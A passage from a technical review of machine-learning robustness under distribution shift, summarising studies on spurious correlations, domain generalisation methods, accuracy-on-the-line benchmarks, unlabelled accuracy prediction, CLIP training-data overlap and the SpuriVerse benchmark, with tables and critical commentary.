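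Which part of the error was largest depended on the dataset. In the study's version of Colored MNIST, each domain has its own set of colours for the digits. Every method, including ERM, learned features that didn't reveal which training domain an image came from but still distinguished the new domains from the training ones. The features could separate the digits within each domain, so almost all the error came from the last two parts. Only one method, which penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain, learned features that were invariant across all the domains. With the right penalty strength, its test error fell to 9%, the same as its training error.

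The opposite problem occurred on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The features became similar across old and new hospitals but lost information needed to detect tumours in the new ones. The error did not correlate with how hard it was to identify the hospital from the features. Matching features across domains was therefore not enough for good generalisation.

Galstyan and colleagues then took a network that had trained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features, and trained only the final classifier on Camelyon17. These are the error rates on the two hospitals outside the training set:

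| Features and training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, ERM | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen, ERM | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Frozen, ERM without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, spectral decoupling | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, group DRO with hospitals as groups | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Frozen, IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Changing the features cut the test error by 21 points, while the choice of training method made a difference of about one point. Freezing may not explain the whole reduction, because the frozen network also had a different design and had been trained on many more images. But the result is consistent with the DFR figures, which also depended heavily on what the network had learned beforehand.

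### Generative classifiers

An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li and colleagues built such classifiers from current generative models, without group or domain labels. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise added to a picture. To classify a picture of a bird, they added noise to it 100 times, had the model predict the noise under each class label, and chose the label with the lowest average error. For text, they trained a language model with a class marker at the start of each passage, and chose the class that made the whole passage most probable.

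One argument for training generative models is that it avoids gradient starvation, in which a model stops learning other features once one feature predicts the label well. A generative model has to account for both the bird in a photo and the water behind it, so it keeps learning about both.

They compared the approach with ERM and three methods for spurious correlations, including Just Train Twice and DFR. They trained the classifiers from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where they give accuracy at a new hospital:

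| Dataset | ERM, ordinary data | Generative, ordinary data | ERM, shifted data | Best other method, shifted data | Generative, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

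The generative classifier scored highest under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, but its margins varied widely. On CelebA it beat class-balanced retraining by half a point. It also lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy on CivilComments. Its Waterbirds score is impressive for a model trained from scratch, but well below the scores of group DRO and DFR, which use group labels and pretrained networks.

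Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the generative model's advantage. On CivilComments, the discriminative model's gradients on majority examples soon vanished, while the generative model's gradients stayed about the same size for majority and minority examples. Training one model to predict both the text and the label gave 35.4% worst-group accuracy, against 35.7% for predicting the label alone, so the advantage doesn't come simply from learning to model text. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds.

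One of Li and colleagues' checks is less reassuring than they suggest. Their diffusion models worked on compressed images, and the compression network had been trained on other images. When they replaced it with a linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon17 but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds. Much of the Waterbirds gain therefore depended on outside data, although 61.7% is still far above ERM's accuracy.

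They also studied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$, where $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class means. In their test data, the invariant feature is the label $y$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious feature is $\pm B$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time. At $\sigma=0.15$, LDA barely used the spurious feature, while logistic regression relied on it until it was trained on thousands of examples. At $\sigma=0.6$, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

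This follows from the formula. With unlimited data, the invariant feature contributes $2/\sigma^2$ to the score of a typical example, and the spurious feature contributes 4.4, whatever the value of $B$. At $\sigma=0.15$ the invariant contribution is 88.9, so the spurious one hardly matters. At $\sigma=0.6$ it is only 5.6, and LDA gets about 37% of minority examples wrong. LDA relies more on the feature that varies least within each class. That is usually the invariant feature, but a strong enough correlation with the label can make it the spurious one. If the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time, it would contribute about 500, and LDA would get nearly every minority example wrong even at $\sigma=0.15$.

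The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Classifying one picture into two classes takes 200 runs of a network with 395 million parameters, while a standard ResNet-50, which has 26 million, needs one run. Li and colleagues say this is too much computation to be practical at present.

### Choosing a model with two minority examples

Every method in this section has settings that must be chosen using validation data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods on datasets with very few minority examples. In most tasks, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They first trained a biased network with ERM, then tried to repair it with each method.

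DFR had only 32 images for retraining, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was almost zero and the last layer barely changed. On ovarian follicle images, where DFR had 372 for retraining and the network had not fitted them all, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. Group DRO usually did better than DFR. On a synthetic task with coloured squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, while DFR reached 4.8%.

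These conditions disadvantaged both methods, because DFR normally uses pictures the network has not trained on, and group DRO normally guides training from the start.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped develop. It alters each picture just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. This creates new minority examples, but it requires a reliable teacher. In these tests the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked.

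Delzer and Bender chose most models by their average accuracy over the four groups. In a validation set with groups of 98, 2, 2 and 98 pictures, each minority picture accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that average and each majority picture for about a quarter of a point. If one model classifies 80% of a minority group correctly and another 50%, the better model scores higher on two random pictures from that group 56% of the time. The two tie 33% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 11% of the time.

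Some of the results were erratic. On a task about smiling faces, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool, although only 20% of the pictures the tool put in one minority group belonged there. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason, but they did not test this with larger ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because another method also improved with the tool's labels on the follicle images, where the smallest validation group had about a dozen pictures.

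### Can one method cover all the mechanisms?

Nagarajan and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a single method could deal with all the failures they identified. No method tested so far has done so. LDA is a useful case because it avoids both skews in some of the earlier examples, and its formula makes the other failures easy to check.

LDA computes its weights from a formula rather than by gradient steps. The formula uses averages over all the examples, so a few hard cases have limited influence. In the worked example of geometric skew, 10% of animals are in the minority, and hard cases make up 10% of the majority but none of the minority. LDA gives the invariant feature 3.5 times the weight of the spurious one, and correctly classifies the hard minority cases that the max-margin classifier gets wrong. LDA also solves the task with mixed features, like the line in the blue channel.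 With a little noise added so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse, LDA gives almost no weight to the coordinate that contains the spurious feature.

LDA fails on the other small tasks. When the invariant feature is noisy, it learns the same combined rule as before, which loses accuracy when the correlation reverses. When the two features add up to 1 or −1, it gives them equal weight, as the max-margin classifier does. It still works with many weak cues, but if each agrees with the label 55% of the time and $\sigma=0.15$, about 4,400 of them together outweigh the invariant feature.

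When the invariant feature itself takes values absent from the training data, LDA puts the boundary in the middle of the gap and fails like the max-margin classifier. Ahuja and colleagues' impossibility result covers this case, so a better training objective can't solve it without new data or an assumption about where the boundary lies.

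## Whether ordinary test scores predict accuracy under shift

Someone choosing between trained models usually has no labelled data from the conditions the model will face, so they go by ordinary test scores. On most real datasets, models with better ordinary scores also do better under shift. But in the earlier example with a noisy invariant feature, the rule that combined the invariant and spurious features scored higher on ordinary data than the rule that used only the invariant one, and lower once the spurious correlation reversed.

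### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large image networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on held-out data from both, and plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. The points then fell close to a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

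| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes in pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
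| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the model's settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The lines did not follow the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, so accuracy could fall a lot under shift, but by a predictable amount. Error bounds like that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues don't explain why the drop was predictable, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

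The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The pattern also did not hold when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures ($R^2 = 0.44$). Noise with the same covariance as the pictures gave a much closer linear fit ($R^2 = 0.93$).

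They had predicted this difference from a simple model. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and moves the means by a distance $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

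$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ and leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy gets about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

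The argument holds only if $\Delta$ is unrelated to $\theta$. When a spurious correlation reverses, the means move in the opposite direction to the weights that training put on the spurious feature, so the last term is no longer small. Miller and colleagues similarly note that the argument can fail when an adversary picks the shift after seeing the classifiers.

### Reading the slope as reassurance

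When models' accuracy under shift is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data, the observed lines slope upwards. They would slope downwards if models differed mainly in how much they relied on a spurious feature, because those that relied on it more would do better on ordinary data and worse after the correlation reversed. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), in many of the field's benchmarks this is treated as a reason to dismiss spurious correlations.

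An upward line doesn't show that models ignore the spurious feature, because models also differ in how well they detect the invariant feature. In the noisy example, suppose a better network halves the noise in its reading of the invariant feature and then combines the two features in the best way for the training data. Ordinary accuracy rises from 86.8% to 98.0%, and accuracy after the reversal rises from 74.9% to 96.6%. Yet both networks use the spurious feature, and both would do better after the reversal without it (84.1% and 97.7%). The upward line shows only that differences in general competence outweigh differences in reliance on the spurious feature. Reliance shared by all the models would lower the whole line without changing its direction.

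### Noisy labels can reverse the slope

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, can make the slope between ID and OOD accuracy negative. They trained small networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of deliberate label noise until each network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had no wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little noise, but with more noise, the networks with better ID accuracy had worse OOD accuracy.

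They repeated this with satellite images, in a version of FMoW where the region of the world correlates with the label, using more than 400 training runs:

| Training labels | Networks fit all of them? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy (probability 0.5) | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy (probability 0.5) | No | Positive, but weaker |

The networks in the last row were smaller, more strongly regularised or stopped early. Spurious correlation alone was therefore not enough to reverse the slope in these experiments, and further tests suggested that noise alone wasn't either.

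Their theory concerns nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label. A linear classifier that memorises wrong labels has to put weight on such features, much as the classifier of Puli and colleagues used columns of noise to fit its minority examples. Those weights do little harm while the nuisance features keep the same distribution. Suppose a shift now changes only the nuisance features, and the classifier uses $k$ of them. The theorem has three conditions:

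- Each of these $k$ weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
- The average shift goes against the weights. Its effect on the score is at least $\gamma$ per unit of total nuisance weight, in the negative direction.
- No positive score exceeds $\tau\gamma k$.

If $C$ is the largest positive score and the shift in each feature varies independently with scale $\sigma$, an input that the classifier had labelled positive gets a negative label after the shift with probability at least

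$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

For example, with 100 nuisance weights of size 0.1, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, the shift lowers the score by 5 on average, with random variation of about 1, so the label changes with probability at least 98.9%. With only 25 such weights, the average drop is 1.25, so the third condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

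More training data can make this worse. At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and memorising them spreads weight over more nuisance features. In a linear simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that extra data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

The result depends heavily on the condition that the shift goes against the weights. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift exactly perpendicular to the weights is very unlikely, so slight misalignment is enough. But if the signs of the memorising weights are unrelated to the shift, $\gamma$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, and $\Gamma$ stops growing as the classifier uses more nuisance features. The same near-perpendicularity produces the straight line in the theory of Miller and colleagues. A noise probability of 0.5 is also far higher than expected in a carefully labelled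 dataset. The experiments show that the slope isn't always positive, but they don't establish how often ordinary training reverses it.

### Benchmarks that leave the correlation intact

Another reply is that the popular benchmarks don't test whether models rely on spurious features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but lacks such a shift. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, that the non-causal correlation must reverse out of distribution or its signal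 must become weak enough relative to its noise.

In the noisy example, the spurious feature averages 1 for positive examples in training. If that average falls to 0.5 at test time, the combined rule scores 84.3%, still slightly ahead of the invariant rule's 84.1%. If it falls to 0.25, the combined rule scores 82.9% and is behind. The break-even point is about 0.47, so a benchmark that halves the strength of this spurious correlation would still rank the combined rule first.

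Stanford HAI's article describes a dataset in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. Testing the model on images from a different hospital won't reveal this problem if that hospital also X-rays most of its patients after treatment, because the tube will still indicate a collapsed lung in most cases.

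Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. This may help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found ordinary training so hard to beat in DomainBed, since discarding a spurious feature gains nothing where the feature still helps. To build better benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break correlations that had held for years. They also advise against averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide the few with a harmful shift.

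The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests robustness to harmful spurious correlations. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the line, even though there was no spurious feature whose link to the label could change. For benchmarks that do show a line, the argument establishes only that they can't measure this kind of robustness. A defender of those benchmarks could reply that new hospitals, new cameras and later satellite images are the shifts users meet, and that if correlations usually survive them, harmful reversals may be uncommon. Settling that requires looking for harmful reversals within the benchmarks.

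### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the benchmarks for groups of examples on which the slope is negative. Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and recording which OOD examples each one classifies correctly. It then gives each OOD example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

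$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}})+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is a model's accuracy on the weighted examples, $S$ is the number of examples to select, and the correlation runs across models, after the probit transformation. The penalty holds the selection near the chosen size, and the weights end up close to 0 or 1. These are the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which the paper uses as its threshold for a negative relation:

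| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest negative subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (objects, four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
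| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full OOD set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. In Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 over all the pictures from the new location and −0.77 over 1,000 selected ones. In PACS, it was 0.81 over the full set and about zero over a selected 60%. Some small subsets had more extreme correlations, such as −0.92 over ten VLCS pictures.

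One objection is that anyone who searches for examples with a negative correlation will find some. Without the probit transformation, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset is the average of the covariances for the individual examples in it. Suppose 25 of 100 examples have a covariance of +5 and the other 75 have −1. The total is +50, so accuracy on the full set rises with ID accuracy, but removing the 25 leaves three-quarters of the data with a negative slope. A subset with a negative slope exists whenever even one example has a negative covariance, so finding one means little by itself.

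Those examples could have negative covariances by chance, because the number of models is limited. Salaudeen and colleagues tested for this by using separate groups of models to select examples, tune the method and measure the final correlation. A pattern due only to chance would disappear on the held-out models. Their conclusions held, even when the selection models and the held-out models came from different architecture families, although the strength of the correlation changed. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. The pattern therefore reflects how models trained on these data behave.

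It is harder to establish that a spurious correlation is the cause, because wrong labels could produce the same result. In a task with two classes, a model that gives the true answer on a mislabelled picture is marked wrong, so better models would score worse on such pictures. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the most frequently misclassified examples, where the correlation was near zero, and concluded that they had not merely found hard or mislabelled cases. That comparison doesn't rule out label errors, because nearly all models fail on the most misclassified examples, which leaves little variation in accuracy to correlate with anything.

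Another result in the paper is better evidence against label errors. Vision-language models, which can classify pictures from a written description of each class without training on the dataset, had positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the labels were wrong, the better vision-language models should also have scored worse on these examples. The negative slope therefore seems to come from something that models learn from the ID training set. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean vision-language models are robust, since both sets may be unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

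The evidence that the subsets are coherent is mixed. Independently selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. For the chest X-rays, patient records showed that a category of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, while the share of healthy patients was almost the same in both. The other datasets mostly lack such records. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected pictures, but the answers were inconsistent and included "extreme weather conditions" for both PACS and Terra Incognita. In the abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the researchers wrote that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling different examples, which fits this evidence better than the preprint's "is often".

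### Equal scores, different models

Models with the same ordinary test score can differ widely in OOD accuracy even when the line fits almost perfectly. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the probit scale, and the line has an $R^2$ of 0.99. The standard deviation around the line is then 0.07, or about 2 percentage points for models near 80% accuracy. A plot that includes both poor and excellent models can therefore have a high $R^2$ but be little help in choosing among the best few.

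D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors can behave very differently in use, though people tend to treat them as interchangeable. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks had almost identical ordinary test scores, but their scores on some artificially corrupted pictures varied much more. The researchers found similar problems in medical imaging when they tested models on images from a type of retinal camera absent from the training data, and when they compared accuracy on different skin types.

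The square of cows and camels is underspecified in this sense, because many linear rules classify all four corners correctly and ordinary test data cannot distinguish between them. Geometric and statistical skew describe which of these rules gradient descent tends towards. This bias is in the same direction in every run, and differences between seeds add variation to it. Averaging several runs may reduce the variation but would not remove the bias, and only a test in which the background changes would reveal either the bias or the variation.

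### Predicting accuracy without labels

A user who has inputs from the new conditions but no labels for them can try to estimate accuracy from the model's own behaviour. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods for this on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Among them were:

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, finds a confidence level such that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. The share of new inputs above that level is the predicted accuracy.
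- Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does.
- Agreement measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement often follows a similar one, and measuring agreement requires no labels.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the labels that a model predicts on new inputs with the true labels in the validation data. The more they differ, the lower the predicted accuracy.

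For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means that the method put the models in exactly the right order, and they counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7:

| Shifted dataset | ATC | DoC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
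| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

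Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but the results are more mixed. Nine methods were effective on NICO++, a dataset of natural photographs, and only four on ImageNet with corruptions. The agreement method did well on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy under shift has a close linear relationship with ordinary test accuracy. It ranked the models largely backwards on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship.

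The three datasets with the lowest average scores all have groups defined by a strong spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are confidently wrong about these groups, as when a model labels a blond man as not blond because most blond people in the training set were women. The cows and camels example shows why confidence doesn't reveal such errors. A classifier that goes by background is 90% confident on every training picture. After the swap, grass and sand are as common as before, so its average confidence is unchanged and DoC predicts 90% accuracy, although the true accuracy is zero.

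COT's near-perfect reversal on Waterbirds probably comes from the test set's mix of labels. The test set contains only waterbirds on land, whereas most of the ordinary data are landbirds. A model that gets every test picture right predicts only waterbirds, which is as far as possible from the usual mix, so COT gives the best models the worst scores. The same would happen with any test set from a single uncommon class, with or without a spurious correlation.

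Yu and colleagues checked the role of spurious correlation by predicting accuracy separately for each of the seven classes in PACS. These test sets also have a single label, but they lack such a strong spurious correlation. The check used only the five methods that don't need a variety of labels, which leaves out COT. Their correlations with true accuracy averaged between 0.64 and 0.79 on the PACS classes, compared with worst-group averages of 0.29 for Waterbirds, 0.28 for CelebA and −0.50 for CheXpert. The worst-group test sets are small, with only 180 pictures for CelebA, so the accuracies used to rank the 30 models are uncertain by several points. That uncertainty could pull a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't explain a clearly negative one like CheXpert's.

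## Failures under shift in pretrained models, language models and agents

To test a model out of distribution, we have to know what its training data did not include. This is easy for a network trained on 4,795 pictures of birds, but much harder for a model trained on a large part of the web. Its training data may include many examples from the domain that a benchmark is meant to hold out, in which case a high score may be ordinary in-distribution accuracy.

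### Near copies and whole styles

OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision-language model, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP recognises drawings of everyday objects far better than networks trained on ImageNet do, but the web contains many drawings, so its training data probably did too. This makes the result weaker evidence of OOD generalisation than many researchers took it to be.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP owed its scores to near copies of the test pictures. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. It contained near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, while ImageNet's own training set contained near copies of only 0.04%. They measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ between a test picture $t$ and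 a training picture $x$ with an existing CLIP model. Then they removed every LAION picture $x$ that was closer to some test picture than anything in ImageNet was:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')\quad\text{for some } t$$

Researchers removed near copies of test images from a set of 201 million pictures and trained new CLIP models on the rest. Removing 8.3 million pictures lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing 5.7 million lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions, from 72.9% to 69.5%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14% on the sketches, so near copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

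This pruning left many drawings in the training set. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, where a rendition is a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified textures. With these labels they trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, and set the threshold so that 98% of the pictures accepted as natural really were. This gave them 57 million natural pictures. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, and compared CLIP models trained on equal numbers of pictures:

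| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The random sample also contains ambiguous pictures, such as collages, so the first two rows don't prove that the missing renditions caused the drop. The third row is better evidence, because adding renditions alone restored the accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, which suggests that more natural photographs would not remove it.

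The two studies are compatible because the first removed only a minority of the drawings. When the researchers ran their new classifier on the pruned training set from 2023, it identified at least 6.4% of the pictures as renditions, or about 12 million (the paper gives 11 million), compared with about 16 million before pruning. CLIP therefore doesn't need close copies of the test drawings, but it does much worse without any drawings. Removing the style takes a region out of the support of the training distribution, while the earlier pruning only reduced the number of examples in that region.

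CLIP still learned something about renditions such as drawings from natural photographs, since its 17.8% accuracy is well above chance. Models trained on more natural photographs also needed far fewer renditions in their training set to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

### Umbrellas in the sunshine

For models whose training data is secret, nobody can count how often umbrellas appear with rain. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in four steps:

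1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o selected 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human annotators kept 194 of them.
3. An image generator made ten pictures with the suspected spurious feature and ten without it for each question, all with the same correct answer.
4. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature.

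In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. Each of the 124 questions has its original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the spurious feature, for a total of 1,364 items.

The last step is a fairly weak filter. With ten pictures in each set, a difference of 30 percentage points is three pictures. A model that was right half the time on both sets would show such a difference by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so about 35% of the time. Some questions may also involve no correlation at all, since in 37% of them the model answered about the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the thing asked about.

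The best of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored 37.9% on the original pictures, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. (The abstract gives 37.1%, which is the best score among the closed-source models.) These scores exaggerate the problem, because every question came from GPT-4o's errors and models often make the same errors. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, at least for models that weren't used to select them. One such model, o4-mini, scored 51.5% on the generated pictures and 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

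The researchers then tested whether training on some spurious correlations helps with others. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, further training on some of the correlations and tested it on the rest:

| Further training | Unseen correlations, original pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with spurious features | 45.6% | 81.4% |
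| Generated pictures with spurious features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene. But the answer suggested by the spurious feature is always wrong in the generated training pictures, so a model could also do well by learning to reject the obvious answer. That habit would carry over to unseen spurious correlations but hurt performance on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The 14-point fall on ordinary questions is consistent with this. A test in which half of the umbrellas appeared in the rain would help to distinguish between these explanations. The exact gains are also uncertain because the held-out set had only about 25 original questions.

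Prompting helped less than training. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about the level of guessing.

### Judging answers without the picture

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement, either to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that receive a picture, a question and an answer. Each training example has two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. They trained a model on each of three datasets and tested it on all three, giving three ID tests and six OOD tests. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the ID tests and 68.1% on the OOD tests, where guessing would give 50%.

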